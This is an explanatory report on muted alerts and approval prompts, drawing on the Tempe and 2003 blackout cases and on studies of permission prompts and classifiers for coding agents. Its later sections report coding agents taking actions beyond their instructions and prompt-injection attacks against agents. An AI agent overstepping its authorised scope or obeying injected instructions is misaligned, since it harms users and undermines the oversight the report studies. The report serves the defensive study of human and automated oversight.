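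Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions and so lost track of where she was going. It also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. These faults took up more than four of the 5.6 seconds available, while the suppression took up one.

The limits on braking may also have mattered more than the delay. The software could increase its braking force only gradually, and it would not brake hard if that could only soften a collision, not prevent it. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had braked from the moment the software predicted the collision, the impact speed would have been more than 30 mph at the rate the software then allowed, and a little over 20 mph under the limit Uber adopted later.

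The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had fitted collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. They did so because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands, not because of nuisance alerts. In Volvo's simulations, its system would have warned the operator 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking at 1.4 seconds. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but in closed-track tests at a British test centre, the standard car also either avoided a dummy or slowed substantially.

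An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, according to the NTSB. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip.

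It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had replaced its two-person crews with single operators about five months earlier and rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing them. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the state's insufficient oversight of testing.

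When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had made several changes:

- Volvo's warning and braking stayed on. Uber had changed its radar frequencies and agreed with Volvo which system's braking command would take priority.
- Uber's software no longer delayed braking, and it braked hard even if it could only reduce the force of a collision.
- It kept an object's previous positions when the classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
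- A second employee rode in the car. A camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.

Uber removed the suppression in stages, testing the effect as it went, and reported no increase in needless hard braking. But it had cut its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph and was driving a one-mile loop, so the result does not show that the software could have avoided needless hard braking without the suppression on the faster road in Tempe.

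### Three meanings of silence

An operator may hear no alerts because nothing is wrong, because someone has muted them, or because the alerting system has broken down. The operator in Tempe could not tell by ear whether the road was clear or an emergency alert was being suppressed. In 2003, the alerting system in an Ohio control room broke down, and for more than an hour operators thought conditions were normal.

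On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm program at FirstEnergy, an electricity company, stalled while processing an alarm. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* puts the last valid alarm at 14:14. The rest of the control system generally went on collecting accurate data, but no alarms reached the screens or the printed logs, and the operators received no signal that the alarm program had failed.

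At 14:41 the main server failed. The software, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Each failure sent a page to the company's IT staff, but there is no sign that they told the control room. By 15:08 they had restarted the main server. Its diagnostic checks showed every process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. They had not asked the operators whether alarms were coming through, and the alarm program was still frozen.

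Meanwhile, high-voltage lines were touching overgrown trees, and three of the lines shut down, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. At 15:42 a control-room operator told the IT staff about the missing alarms, 88 minutes after the last alarm had arrived. The failures spread, and the blackout left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

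The operators had other evidence, because neighbouring companies and their own field staff telephoned to ask about lines that seemed to have tripped. When one neighbour reported a brief trip at 14:27, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed this as inaccurate or irrelevant because it did not match what his own tools showed. A broken alarm system can thus do more harm than no alarm system, since operators may take the absence of an alarm as evidence against accurate reports.

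NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, blames decisions and failures to act, not the failure of the alarm processor. One failure was not keeping trees away from the lines. Another, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, was that FirstEnergy had no procedures to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working. If operators had known that the alarms had stopped, they could have scanned the screens by hand, though slowly, or asked their neighbours, who were still receiving accurate data.

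Frequent alerts give operators a crude way to notice a breakdown, because the alerts stop. In the invented fleet, an alert arrives about every four minutes. If the arrivals are random, a 20-minute gap has a probability of about 0.5%, so an operator might well suspect a fault. After an audit that cuts the load to 40 alerts a shift, the same gap has a probability of 19% and would seem ordinary. A gap would have to last about an hour to be as suspicious as 20 minutes was before the audit. A team that reduces its alerts therefore needs to add a separate check that the system still works.

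The check has to cover the whole route from the fault to the screen. FirstEnergy's diagnostics tested whether programs were running but did not detect that one was producing nothing. In a fleet, software could regularly insert a marked test fault at the vehicle's end and confirm that it reaches the operator's display, disturbing the operator only if it fails to arrive. This software should run on separate equipment from the alert system so that one breakdown does not stop both.

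The screen can then display the three meanings of silence differently, for example as "no alerts, last test 40 seconds ago", "2 alerts muted" and "alerts not working". The time of the last test matters because a display can appear to be working when it isn't. The paper charts in FirstEnergy's control room kept scrolling after the servers failed, but the pens drew flat lines at the last measured values, and the investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

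A restart may also erase the system's record of what people had muted. The OPC Foundation says that the system should recover its muted states after a restart, but must treat an alarm as unmuted if it cannot tell whether the alarm was muted. WinCC OA's *Alarm shelving restrictions and notes* reports that its muted states survive a switch to a backup server. Both choices are sensible. An alert that stays muted by accident can do much more harm than an unwanted alert, which takes some of the operator's attention.

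### Rules for safe muting

Accidents can suggest muting rules but do not show whether those rules work, and no experiment appears to have compared control rooms with different ones. The rules below are based, to different degrees, on the failures just described, plant practice and arithmetic.

**Mutes should be as narrow as possible.** The technicians at Guam silenced the warning in 96% of its area. Mapping the nuisance alerts would have shown whether a smaller area was enough. In a fleet, the default should be to mute one type of alert on one vehicle, or at one place where a bridge or a parked lorry keeps triggering it. Blanket permissions for software agents raise the same question of scope.

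**Every mute should expire.** The expected number of dangers a mute hides is their rate multiplied by the mute's duration. Suppose one vehicle's obstacle alert catches a real danger once in 20 eight-hour shifts. Shelving the alert for half an hour has about a 1 in 320 chance of hiding a real danger. If the vehicle works one shift a day, a mute that someone forgets to remove will hide about 18 in a year.

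The OPC model lets a plant set a maximum shelving time for each alarm, and the system rejects any longer request. This maximum is optional, so a buyer should check that the supplier has included it and that the plant has set it. Operators can get around a short limit by shelving the alarm again each time it returns. If they do this three times in a shift, the system could send a repair request.

Whether an expiry time is short enough depends on the danger. Half an hour may be safe for a warning about tyre wear. Uber's suppression lasted one second, but in that time the car travelled about 19 metres towards the pedestrian.

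**Muted alerts should stay visible in a list of their own.** EEMUA defines a shelved alarm as one removed from the displayed list, so without a second list the operator must remember it. WinCC OA's dashboard counts shelved, suppressed and out-of-service alarms and updates the figures every 30 seconds. A count helps, but an operator also needs to see which alerts are muted, who muted them, why and until when.

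The WinCC OA manual describes a setting in which the system still generates alerts but leaves them out of the plant's performance figures. A team that judges its alert scheme by such figures could improve them by muting more alerts, so it should also report to managers the number of muted alerts alongside the number that reached operators.

**Operators should hand over a list of muted alerts at the end of a shift.** The case for this rule is mostly common sense, since the next operator may not otherwise know what is muted. Many control rooms already hold a handover briefing, which should include the list. When the tower controller at Guam came on duty before the crash, for example, his colleague briefed him on the state of the airport's equipment, among other things.

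A newcomer may also question what everyone else has stopped noticing. At FirstEnergy, a technician arriving for the next shift found a dead terminal at a remote site and phoned the control room at 14:36, before any of the three lines had failed. The incoming operator could therefore be asked to accept each muted alert individually, and any they do not accept would return.

European Union rules for new cars use a similar reset. Drivers can switch off the system that warns them when they exceed the speed limit, but it comes back on each time they start the car, so the next driver does not inherit the mute. This is stricter than timed shelving in that nobody can make the setting permanent, but looser in that the warning can stay off for a whole long drive. Drivers who dislike the warning may learn to switch it off at every start without thinking, and operators could do the same at every login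 if too many alerts come back at once.

**A muted alert should return if the danger grows.** An operator who mutes an alert has judged the situation at that moment. If a vehicle's battery warning is shelved at 20% charge, it should return at 10% even if the shelving period has not ended. The OPC model does not guarantee this, so the worse state needs its own alert. A version of this rule could have silenced the milder altitude warnings at Guam and let through those for aircraft about to hit the ground.

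**Someone or something else should keep watch while an alert is muted.** This rule has the strongest support from the accidents. At Guam, the muted warning would have mattered less if the controller had been following the flight. At Tempe, the only backup during the suppression was an operator distracted by her phone. Before muting an alert, a team should name what will catch the danger in the meantime and confirm that it is working. The backup should not depend on the same sensor, server or person as the muted alert.

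Independent watchers in neighbouring control rooms called FirstEnergy, but their calls did not help. A backup also needs a way to get operators to act when the main system shows no alert. For example, a fleet could require operators to check a vehicle's cameras directly when they get an outside report of danger, even if the interface shows no alert.

**Reviewing mutes and testing what they hide.** In its first evaluation at Guam, the FAA recorded the inhibition but did not assign anyone to correct it. For each long-standing mute, a review should therefore end with a decision to repair the fault, retune the alert, delete the alert through a proper audit, or renew the mute with a new end date and a named owner.

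Reading the settings is not enough either. After the crash, the FAA recertified the altitude warning at all 193 sites that had it, and found one where the settings did not match a newly installed radar. It also flew aircraft through the airspace at 23 sites. According to the NTSB, the flight at Florence, South Carolina, revealed an inhibited area that nobody had known about. A fleet team can similarly send test faults through every type of alert, including those it believes are switched on.

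## Approval prompts for AI agents

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software and take actions on the developer's computer, such as editing files, running commands and calling outside services. Many agents pause before an action and show the developer an approval prompt. An operator can ignore an alert and keep working, but an agent stops until its prompt is answered, and the quickest way to restart it is to click "approve".

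### How users reduce the prompts

In its original default setting, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked before running a command or changing a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users can reduce the prompts in several ways. They can write an allow-rule, which names a type of command that may run without asking. They can click "don't ask again" on a prompt. Or they can start the agent in a bypass mode, which skips the prompts altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows how common these habits had become by mid-2026:

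| Way of reducing prompts | How common |
|---|---|
| Wrote an allow-rule for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Began with bypass mode on | 25% of interactive sessions |

The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some rules are narrow, such as permission to run a code formatter, but 5% of users allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers equivalent in practice to allowing every shell command. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad.

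An allow-rule in a settings file mutes approval prompts indefinitely, so it breaks the rules for safe muting unless someone keeps it narrow and reviews it. Ordinary prompts make it hard to grant narrow permissions. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Options, Not Clicks* that for outside tools, such as an email service, the usual choice is between "allow once" and "always allow". A user who picks "always allow" to send one report has also approved every later email, to any recipient and with any attachment.

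Li and colleagues built a prompt that lets users grant limited permissions, such as allowing only files from one folder to be sent to one recipient. The software asks again when an action exceeds those limits. In a study with 16 people, participants granted lasting limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted lasting unlimited ones with ordinary prompts, and 15 preferred the new prompt. On 984 recorded sequences of actions, the software let 98.3% of harmless actions through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of actions that exceeded what the user had allowed. It would take a longer study to establish whether people choose sensible limits in daily work.

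### Approving actions and rejecting plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts about single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

The contrast shows that people are willing to refuse the agent something, but not that they read plans more carefully. A plan covers many actions, and a user may reject it because of any one of them. If a plan contained 16 actions and the user had a 3% chance of objecting to each, the user would reject about 39% of such plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without paying any more attention to each action. Users may also reject a plan because it is clumsy or incomplete rather than dangerous. To find out whether reviewing plans catches more dangers, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in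 plans and count how many people noticed them.

The 97% approval rate is equally ambiguous on its own. If fewer than 3% of actions deserve refusal, a perfectly attentive user would approve more than 97% of them. A user who refused 3% of prompts at random would have almost the same approval rate but would catch almost none of the actions that deserve refusal. Distinguishing these two users requires a test that includes actions known to be dangerous.

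### An experiment with planted commands

Anthropic ran such a test and published the results in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, though no dangerous command ever ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automatic classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block an action.

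| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The drop looks like fatigue, but Anthropic does not report whether the timing of the planted prompt was randomized, so the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

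Even if fatigue had a real effect, it explains little of the failure, because testers missed about 83% of the commands early on. If everyone had kept performing at the early rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, so fatigue within the session accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses. Shorter sessions or more breaks would have helped little. The reviewer in Turan's simulation, by contrast, starts by catching everything. Anthropic's testers may have brought a habit of clicking from their daily work, failed to understand the commands, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

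The testers would have added little as a second check behind the classifier. They stopped 6 of the 116 commands it missed, which would have raised the total stopped from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). If the testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116, so the commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise as well. Stopping the additional six would have required someone to answer every prompt in 1,053 sessions.

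These results have several limits. The testers were not protecting their own projects, and a developer whose own customer database is at risk may read more carefully. Anthropic sells the product it was assessing. No group received only a few, well-explained prompts, so the experiment compares the classifier with a poor form of human review. It also used only clearly dangerous commands and did not measure how often testers or the classifier would have stopped safe ones.

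Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions where the classifier decided. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so the difference may reflect the kind of work or the kind of user. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged in each mode, so they are not rates of harm across all sessions.

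### Letting a classifier decide

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making this classifier, which it calls "auto mode", the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in auto mode on every plan.

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check. Most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders those actions. Auto mode also sets aside the user's broadest allow-rules, which would otherwise let commands skip the classifier.

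The second pass cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% in a test on 10,000 actions by agents working for Anthropic's own staff. The full system missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

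When a classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. A false block therefore makes the agent try again without interrupting a person. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier blocks 0.4% of safe actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones. Only about one block in six would be correct. A person who received those blocks as alerts might soon stop taking them seriously, but the agent can keep responding to each one.

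Control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, the program stops. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent would need about 5,000 checked actions to reach twenty false blocks, so reaching that limit suggests that the agent keeps attempting things it shouldn't or that the classifier doesn't suit the task. Only blocks count towards either limit, so the user gets no signal if the classifier allows a dangerous action. A user who gets control back has probably not been following the session, and needs a summary of what the classifier blocked and why.

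In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on Anthropic's announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) agrees that constant confirmation does not keep people safe, but objects that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. The objection holds even though the testers did far worse, because a miss rate of one in nine may be acceptable for commands whose damage a developer can repair, but not for commands that could erase a company's only copy of its data. Willison would rather run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could cause harm, so that a wrong approval matters less.

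Willison worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and wants more independent evidence on it. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Anthropic models in auto mode. But even in bypass mode, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the tests provide little evidence of what the classifier adds.

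Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, but its own experiment suggests that this review will achieve little if they only click through the usual prompts.

### Stating the limits of a task in advance

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported from ordinary use. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated why automatic checkers struggle with ambiguity and tested a remedy in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on maintenance tasks with unclear limits. In one task, they asked the agent to delete old experiment files without specifying whose.

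The agents proposed 143 actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised. In 132 of these cases, neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule it broke. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits, such as which owner's files the agent could delete, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Authorised actions blocked, before → after |
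|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Unlike changing the threshold, adding the sentence reduced both kinds of error. A stronger checker model did not reliably help. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

These figures are a best case, because Yang and colleagues wrote the sentences from the same rules that defined the right answers. A real user has to think of the rule beforehand. Still, often only the user knows whose files the agent may delete, so asking about that before the work starts may be more useful than forty prompts about individual deletions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 57% wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65%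 wanted a check before changes to critical or security-sensitive code.

### What people say about their decisions

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People may well overstate their care in a survey, and the results of Anthropic's experiment give some reason to suspect that they do.

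About 77% of the practitioners also said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they did so for unexpected requests. Hospital nurses similarly responded faster to the alarms most likely to be serious. Selective attention works only if dangerous requests look different from the others.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not always check its actions carefully. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code may not reveal an action such as reading a password file.

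Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of developers who knew of none. The difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This does not show that awareness makes people careless, since people who approve more freely may also run into more incidents, but it gives little support for relying on warnings about past incidents to make people more careful.

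Developers who inspected diffs, which show which lines changed, less often approved four risky types of action without careful review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Careful developers may prefer to use diffs, or diffs may make careful review easier by giving people something concrete to check.

### Rules that users write themselves

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people without a software background could control an assistant better by setting rules in advance. In a simulated day, the assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, a model allowed routine actions and asked about the rest. A third group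 chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model screens actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time spent deciding | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The participants who set their own rules stopped the fewest excess actions, mainly because they put off the decision. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then usually approved the action when asked. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group. They felt no less in control than the other groups did. Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, but the original randomised sample gave a similar result.

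The group with the screening model partly makes up for the lack of a condition with few prompts in Anthropic's experiment. The model referred all seven excess actions to the participant and removed eight harmless prompts, which raised the share of prompts about excess actions from 39% to 70%. Participants in this group approved 46% of the excess actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. If discounting had been the main problem, they should have approved a smaller share.

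However, an excess action is not necessarily dangerous or unwanted. Most participants in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and some may have welcomed it. Participants had no money or private messages of their own at stake, and 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone much. The study therefore suggests, but does not prove, that reducing the number of prompts is not enough if people cannot see why they should refuse.

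### Asking about plans, consequences or irreversible steps

Most approval prompts in commercial products show a bare command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs. Under several proposals, people would instead approve something easier to judge.

**Plans.** Some agents, such as Devin, ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. This greatly reduces the number of prompts, but none of the studies described here measured whether people notice a dangerous step in a plan. The agent may also depart from the plan afterwards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Plan approval therefore needs software that compares each action with the plan and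 asks for approval again when they differ. Wu and colleagues found that developers who had stopped an agent for changing more than they requested were more likely to want it to check in when it left the plan (59%, compared with 34% of the other developers).

An action can look harmless when the danger lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor "report.csv". The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains the full invoices. The paper's interface quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action and states its combined effect with the earlier steps, in this case that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. Each statement links to the events behind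 it.

Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of an approval prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests violated the user's restrictions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, restriction and full log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
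| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Organising the same facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference of about eight percentage points could be due to chance. People took more than twice as long with either of the fuller prompts as with the short description, and found them considerably more demanding. They would probably stop reading such prompts if they appeared fifty times a day.

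Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers refused 14% of the planted commands. But the tasks differed. Hossain's volunteers only had to judge requests, half of which were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use, so people would probably catch a smaller share of them than Hossain's volunteers did.

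The statement of consequences must also be correct. In a test by Hossain and colleagues, the software that would produce it detected 89% of 120 violations. A user who had learned to trust the statements might approve the violations it missed without looking further.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files or being able to do so. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval of everything, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. People report problems far more often than uneventful use, so these counts do not show how risky automatic approval or unclear prompts are.

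Zhong and colleagues propose asking less often and making mistakes reversible. Their file system keeps an agent's changes in a separate area until the user reviews and accepts them. It interrupts the user during the work only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual (99%) with fewer interruptions. In 11 other tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the remaining 3, the changes stayed in the separate area, where the user could still reject them. Zhong and colleagues did not test whether users would notice the harmful changes. Users could approve a long list of changes at the end of a session as automatically as they approve a stream of prompts.

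This approach works for files but not for payments or sent emails, and it has limited use for vehicles. A fleet system can hold back a new route until an operator confirms it, but nobody can undo a vehicle's move into a junction. For actions that a user can cancel or reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the agent goes ahead unless the user objects. This is management by exception, and it doesn't protect a user who is looking elsewhere.

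Reserving prompts for irreversible steps would leave time to explain those steps properly. Suppose a session contains 100 actions that would normally need approval, of which three are irreversible. At the median times in Hossain's experiment, 100 short prompts would take 27 minutes, while three full statements of consequences would take less than two. The saving depends on software correctly identifying the three irreversible actions. In a simulation that assumed people tire of prompts, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

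## Testing an alert scheme and watching it in use

Anthropic planted dangerous commands among ordinary prompts to measure how often its testers approved them. A fleet team can use the same method to test whether a new alert scheme helps operators handle more dangers. A trial of an hour or two with a danger every few minutes is cheaper, but it makes designs look better than they are, because people miss more dangers when dangers are rare.

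### Why people miss rare dangers

In 2005, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in pictures somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that the participants missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

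| Share of pictures with a tool | Tools missed, no correction | Tools missed, correction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many people had apparently seen the tool but answered "absent" too quickly. A fleet interface should therefore let operators reopen an alert they have just dismissed. This will not catch every mistake. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites research on harder searches in which a chance to correct the answer did not help.

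*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that no target was there, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the average effect may be too high.

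Experts make the same error at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory and missed 12%. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways besides its higher share of cancers, but all six readers found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

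People miss even severe dangers more often when dangers are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed experiments in which drivers watched road clips lasting a third of a second. When drivers got feedback after each answer, they missed the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when 4% of clips contained a hazard as when 50% did. In a simulation of watching several surveillance cameras, which is closer to fleet work, people missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours and 25% when threats were more frequent, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*.

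Most of these people searched without alerts, whereas an alert directs a fleet operator to one vehicle. The operator must still decide whether the danger is real, and in the invented delivery fleet only 4.5% of alerts signal a real danger. Target prevalence was similar, between 2% and 5%, in most of the rare-target conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed. A one-hour trial with ten dangers and the fleet's usual 15 false alerts would raise the share of alerts that are real to 39%. Operators would then have good reason to take each alert seriously, but would lose it when they returned to ordinary shifts.

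A short trial can also miss a decline in performance as operators tire. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes airport data in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high. The large English study of breast screening found no decline over 200 cases, so a team cannot assume either result for its own operators.

### A test plan

The team should follow these steps in order:

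1. Write down beforehand what the operator must do about each kind of danger, and by when. Otherwise it is tempting to drop awkward cases after seeing the results.
2. Run full-length shifts with as many alerts, true and false, as operators will get in service. Begin in a simulator or with replays of recorded shifts, so that an untested scheme cannot hide a real danger.
3. Plant about one danger per operator per shift, at unpredictable times. In the invented fleet, this raises the number of dangers from six to seven, so they stay rare. Add some harmless look-alikes, such as a plastic bag that resembles an animal, because a test with dangers alone rewards operators who treat everything as real.
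4. Give operators a second task with steps in a fixed order, such as restarting a vehicle's sensors, and let alerts interrupt it.
5. Run the existing scheme under the same conditions with the same operators. Let them practise with the new scheme first, then have half start with each, so that experience does not favour whichever scheme comes second.
6. Compare the two schemes on the four measures below.

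| Measure | How to count it | Why a simpler figure misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers handled | Dangers resolved in time, as a share of all dangers, including those without an alert | Removing useful alerts also lowers the alert count |
| Response time | From the start of the danger to an effective action, giving the median and the slowest tenth | A good median can hide very late responses |
| Wrong interventions | Commands that were needless or made matters worse | An operator who stops every vehicle catches every danger |
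| Errors in the interrupted task | Steps repeated, skipped or never finished | Fast responses may come at the expense of other work |

Operators can report that a sound is painful or a label unclear, but their opinions are a poor measure of safety. In Yan's study of approval prompts, the group that stopped the fewest excess actions felt no less in control than the others. Alert counts can also mislead, as in the formaldehyde plant study.

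### How many dangers to plant

Suppose a scheme, meaning the detector and the operators together, misses a share m of dangers. The chance that it catches all of n planted dangers is

(1 − m)ⁿ

If the miss rate m is 5%, the chance of catching all 59 of 59 planted dangers is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A team that plants 59 dangers and misses none can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. With 58 dangers the chance would be 5.1%, just over the 5% limit for that confidence level.

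One miss is enough to fail this test, and good schemes will often have one. A scheme that misses only 1% of dangers has a 55% chance of catching all 59. The team can allow for a miss or two by planting more:

| Misses allowed | Planted dangers needed to show a miss rate below 5% | Chance that a scheme with a 1% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The team has to choose a row before the test starts. If it plans to plant 59 dangers and extend the test to 93 if the scheme misses one, a scheme with a 5% miss rate has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

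These numbers are feasible for a small operations team. Five operators who each get one planted danger per shift would reach 59 in 12 working days and 93 in 19. A team with less time could plant 29 and, if it missed none, show a miss rate below 10%. Showing a rate below 1% would take 299 planted dangers without a miss, or 60 working days at the five-operator pace.

The result applies to the team as a whole. Each of the five operators would face about 12 planted dangers, and an operator who misses one danger in ten on average would still have a 28% chance of catching all 12. The result also applies only to the kinds of danger in the test, so noticing 59 pedestrians does not show that operators would notice a flooded road.

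The team must also decide where to insert the dangers. At its sensitive setting, the invented fleet's detector misses 5% of dangers, so the whole scheme would miss at least 5% even with perfect operators. Planting alerts after the detector tests only the operators, so the team should then report the detector's miss rate next to the operators'.

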